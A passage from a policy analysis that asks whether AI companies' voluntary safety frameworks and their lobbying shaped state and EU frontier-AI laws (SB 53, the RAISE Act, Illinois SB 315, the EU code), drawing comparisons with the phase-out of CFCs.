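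Maxwell and colleagues also tested part of their theory, using rising membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely. They found that rising membership led firms to release less toxic waste. This shows that firms respond to the threat of a law, but not that their response prevented one.

There is little sign that companies' voluntary practices pre-empted regulation in California. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on the grounds that it focused on the largest models and ignored how people used them, not that companies were already doing enough. Legislators weakened SB 53 in September 2025 by dropping independent audits, cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. But the California Assembly committee attributes these changes to opponents' concerns, so lobbying explains them better than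 the companies' good behaviour does.

Washington offers a more plausible case. The White House considered a compulsory review of new models after the Mythos alarm, but its executive order of June 2026 created only a voluntary scheme. By then five leading developers had agreed to government testing, which may have made compulsion seem less necessary. But the administration had opposed regulation from the start and might have made the same choice without those agreements. Lyon observed that American governments tend to create voluntary programmes when political resistance has already ruled out anything stronger. In that case, the programme results from the failure to pass a law.

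### Companies that want to bind their rivals

A single company that acts ahead of its industry can make a law more likely. Lyon's example is DuPont, once the leading producer of CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. In 1987 an international agreement, the Montreal Protocol, called for a 50 per cent cut in CFC production by 1999 because CFCs were damaging the ozone layer. After new evidence of the damage appeared in March 1988, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs by 1999. In 1990, governments agreed to end production by 2000.

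DuPont's promise was a credible signal that substitutes for CFCs were affordable. It also served DuPont's interests, because the company was ahead of its rivals in developing those substitutes and earned little from CFCs. Lyon thinks the environmental benefits probably outweighed any harm to competition, so a selfish motive doesn't make a law bad.

Anthropic has openly said that it wants the law to bind its competitors. In its endorsement of SB 53, it warned that developers might otherwise cut back their safety work to compete, and welcomed "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional". The table shows where companies stood on this and other proposals. It relies mainly on the Future of Life Institute's record of their lobbying and the institute's later update.

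| Proposal | Support | Opposition or efforts to weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2022 to 2023 | None on record from a leading developer | Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Elon Musk of xAI, and Anthropic cautiously after changes it had sought | Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI |
| SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic | TechNet, which represents Google, and other trade groups |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | Anthropic and OpenAI when the governor signed it, though both also called for a federal law | Trade groups linked to Google and Meta, before the final version |
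| SB 315, 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress |

The record on SB 53 only partly fits this explanation. OpenAI, Meta and xAI already had frameworks and could also have gained from binding less careful developers, but they took no public position. Anthropic announced its support three days after amendments weakened the bill. *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reports that Amodei told KQED the narrower bill balanced safety and progress. Anthropic therefore wanted binding rules, but it is not on record as backing the stricter version.

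Anthropic also praised the bill's exemptions for smaller companies. The opposing trade groups wanted the law to depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to burden small challengers, it would probably have sided with the trade groups on this point, though it may still have wanted to restrain its large rivals.

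The Illinois audit is the best evidence for this explanation. Anthropic already has an outside party check about once a year whether it has followed its own procedures, so a similar legal duty would probably cost it less than it would cost a company with no such review. But Anthropic would also support the audit if it wanted other companies to be safer. If it backed a rule that cost it more than it cost its rivals, that would be better evidence of an unselfish motive.

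OpenAI's change of position needs a different explanation. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, partly because of the bill's rules on outside evaluation and incident reports, yet in 2026 it supported an Illinois bill with versions of both. SB 1047 was much stricter in other ways. It required developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model completely and allowed penalties tied to the cost of training. By 2026 OpenAI also faced laws in California and New York, so it had less to lose from a third, similar law.

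### Why the state laws are alike

Legislators worked from one another's texts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states when he signed it. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, finds that Illinois closely follows the definitions and thresholds in the other two laws. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three laws as an apparently coordinated set, and CSIS reports that important state lawmakers did coordinate.

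Three states that had no such laws now have them, and the latest is in some ways the strictest, which looks like a race to the top. But New York's RAISE Act moved towards California's law by becoming weaker in some respects and stricter in others. The version the legislature first passed protected whistleblowers and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An early draft also required outside audits. The final text dropped the audits and the whistleblower protections, and it adopted California's revenue threshold, which limits the law to large companies. It also became stricter, for example by lowering the number of deaths that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50.

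But a race to the top in the regulatory sense depends on firms that want market access, and legislators can copy another law's text without pressure from those firms. To tell which happened, we need to know who pushed for the second law and what they stood to gain.

OpenAI's support in Illinois is the closest match to Vogel's mechanism. At a committee hearing in April 2026, an OpenAI representative said that Illinois, California and New York could lead with "aligned frameworks" and help set a national direction, as Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. OpenAI already had to obey two similar laws and was supporting a third, much as carmakers did once they had met California's limits.

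But those carmakers could gain an advantage over rivals that sold only at home. The Illinois law offers no such advantage, because its thresholds are nearly the same as California's and so it covers largely the same few companies. OpenAI is more likely to gain from consistent rules. The politicians behind the law also said they acted because Congress had not. The similarity of the three laws is therefore strong evidence that legislators copied and coordinated, but weak evidence for a race to the top in the regulatory sense.

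Companies may still apply the three states' laws elsewhere. Illinois lawmakers estimate that these states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, as it says global companies did with the GDPR. Frankenreiter, however, found that few websites did so. Safety frameworks are different because a company that publishes one on its website for Californians makes it available to everyone. That takes no extra work, so it is weak evidence that companies will extend the other duties beyond the three states.

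CSIS also doubts that American AI rules resemble European ones because of a Brussels effect. It finds that the rules developed together, with many of the same experts, campaigners and companies involved in both. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code. Most of the state bills take their computing threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which EU negotiators also used as a benchmark.

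### Whether the laws are a success for voluntary policies

Anthropic lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code among the successes of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, proposed a more demanding test in October 2023. Under the plan he described in *RSPs are pauses done right*, companies would first promise to stop scaling up their models at certain danger levels until they met safety targets. Governments would then base "hard regulation" of every developer on those promises. He argued that governments are good at dealing with a reckless 20 per cent once the other 80 per cent have committed to a standard.

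A commenter later objected that the post should have said more clearly that voluntary policies were unlikely to be enough. Hubinger replied that government regulation had been an essential step in his plan all along. His case for RSPs therefore depends on regulation as well as voluntary policies.

The state laws are at most a beginning by Hubinger's test. All three require developers to have frameworks, but none specifies when a developer must stop, which was the part of the RSP that mattered most to Hubinger's plan. In February 2026, five months after California passed SB 53, Anthropic withdrew its own general promise to pause, and the law did not prevent it.

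Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, blames the companies for this. In *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow*, he told Axios that they had stalled meaningful regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. The lobbying record supports much of his first point, since Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047 and tried to limit the EU's AI Act. Anthropic's record is mixed. It won changes that softened SB 1047, but it campaigned against a federal ban on state AI laws.

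Tegmark's second point is harder to establish because the record can't show how the race would have gone if the companies had acted differently. Even with their support, a stricter law might have failed, or might have had little effect on developers in other countries.

CSIS found that modest bills passed while stronger ones failed, which could have more than one explanation. Legislators may have found it easier to require what companies already did because those duties were clearly workable. Or companies may have accepted duties they already met and lobbied against the rest. The removal of audit requirements in California and New York suggests that lobbying mattered, since few developers had regular outside audits and trade groups opposed making them mandatory.

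If existing practice limits what legislators can pass, a company that raises its own standard may raise the limit for the next law. The success of the Illinois audit offers some support for this idea, but it is one case, and SB 1047 had proposed outside audits two years earlier. As Ayres feared, companies might also improve more slowly if they expect each voluntary step to become compulsory.

### How to record a law

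A reviewer should record each law once, under the mechanism its history best supports, and never count it as an additional voluntary adoption. If the history is mixed, the reviewer should note the other influences in the same entry.

| Law | Main mechanism | What company practice contributed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Legislators wrote a narrower bill after the veto of SB 1047 | Part of the template, and Anthropic's support |
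| RAISE Act | Legislators responded to what the sponsor saw as broken voluntary commitments, then moved closer to California's text | Part of the template |
| SB 315 | Legislators copied two other states and added an audit | An indirect influence through those states' laws, and the support of Anthropic and OpenAI |
| EU code | Experts, companies and officials worked out the details of an existing EU law | One influence among several |

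Frameworks that developers write to comply with these laws belong under the same entries. A developer's signature on the EU code is also weak evidence about voluntary norms, because the AI Act already imposes the underlying duties.

A company can still add to the evidence for voluntary norms by doing something the law does not require. If a developer too small to be covered by SB 53 published a detailed framework after a competitor did, that could be a new voluntary adoption. The same is true if a large developer let an outside auditor judge whether its safeguards are good enough, because the Illinois audit checks only whether the company has followed its own plan.
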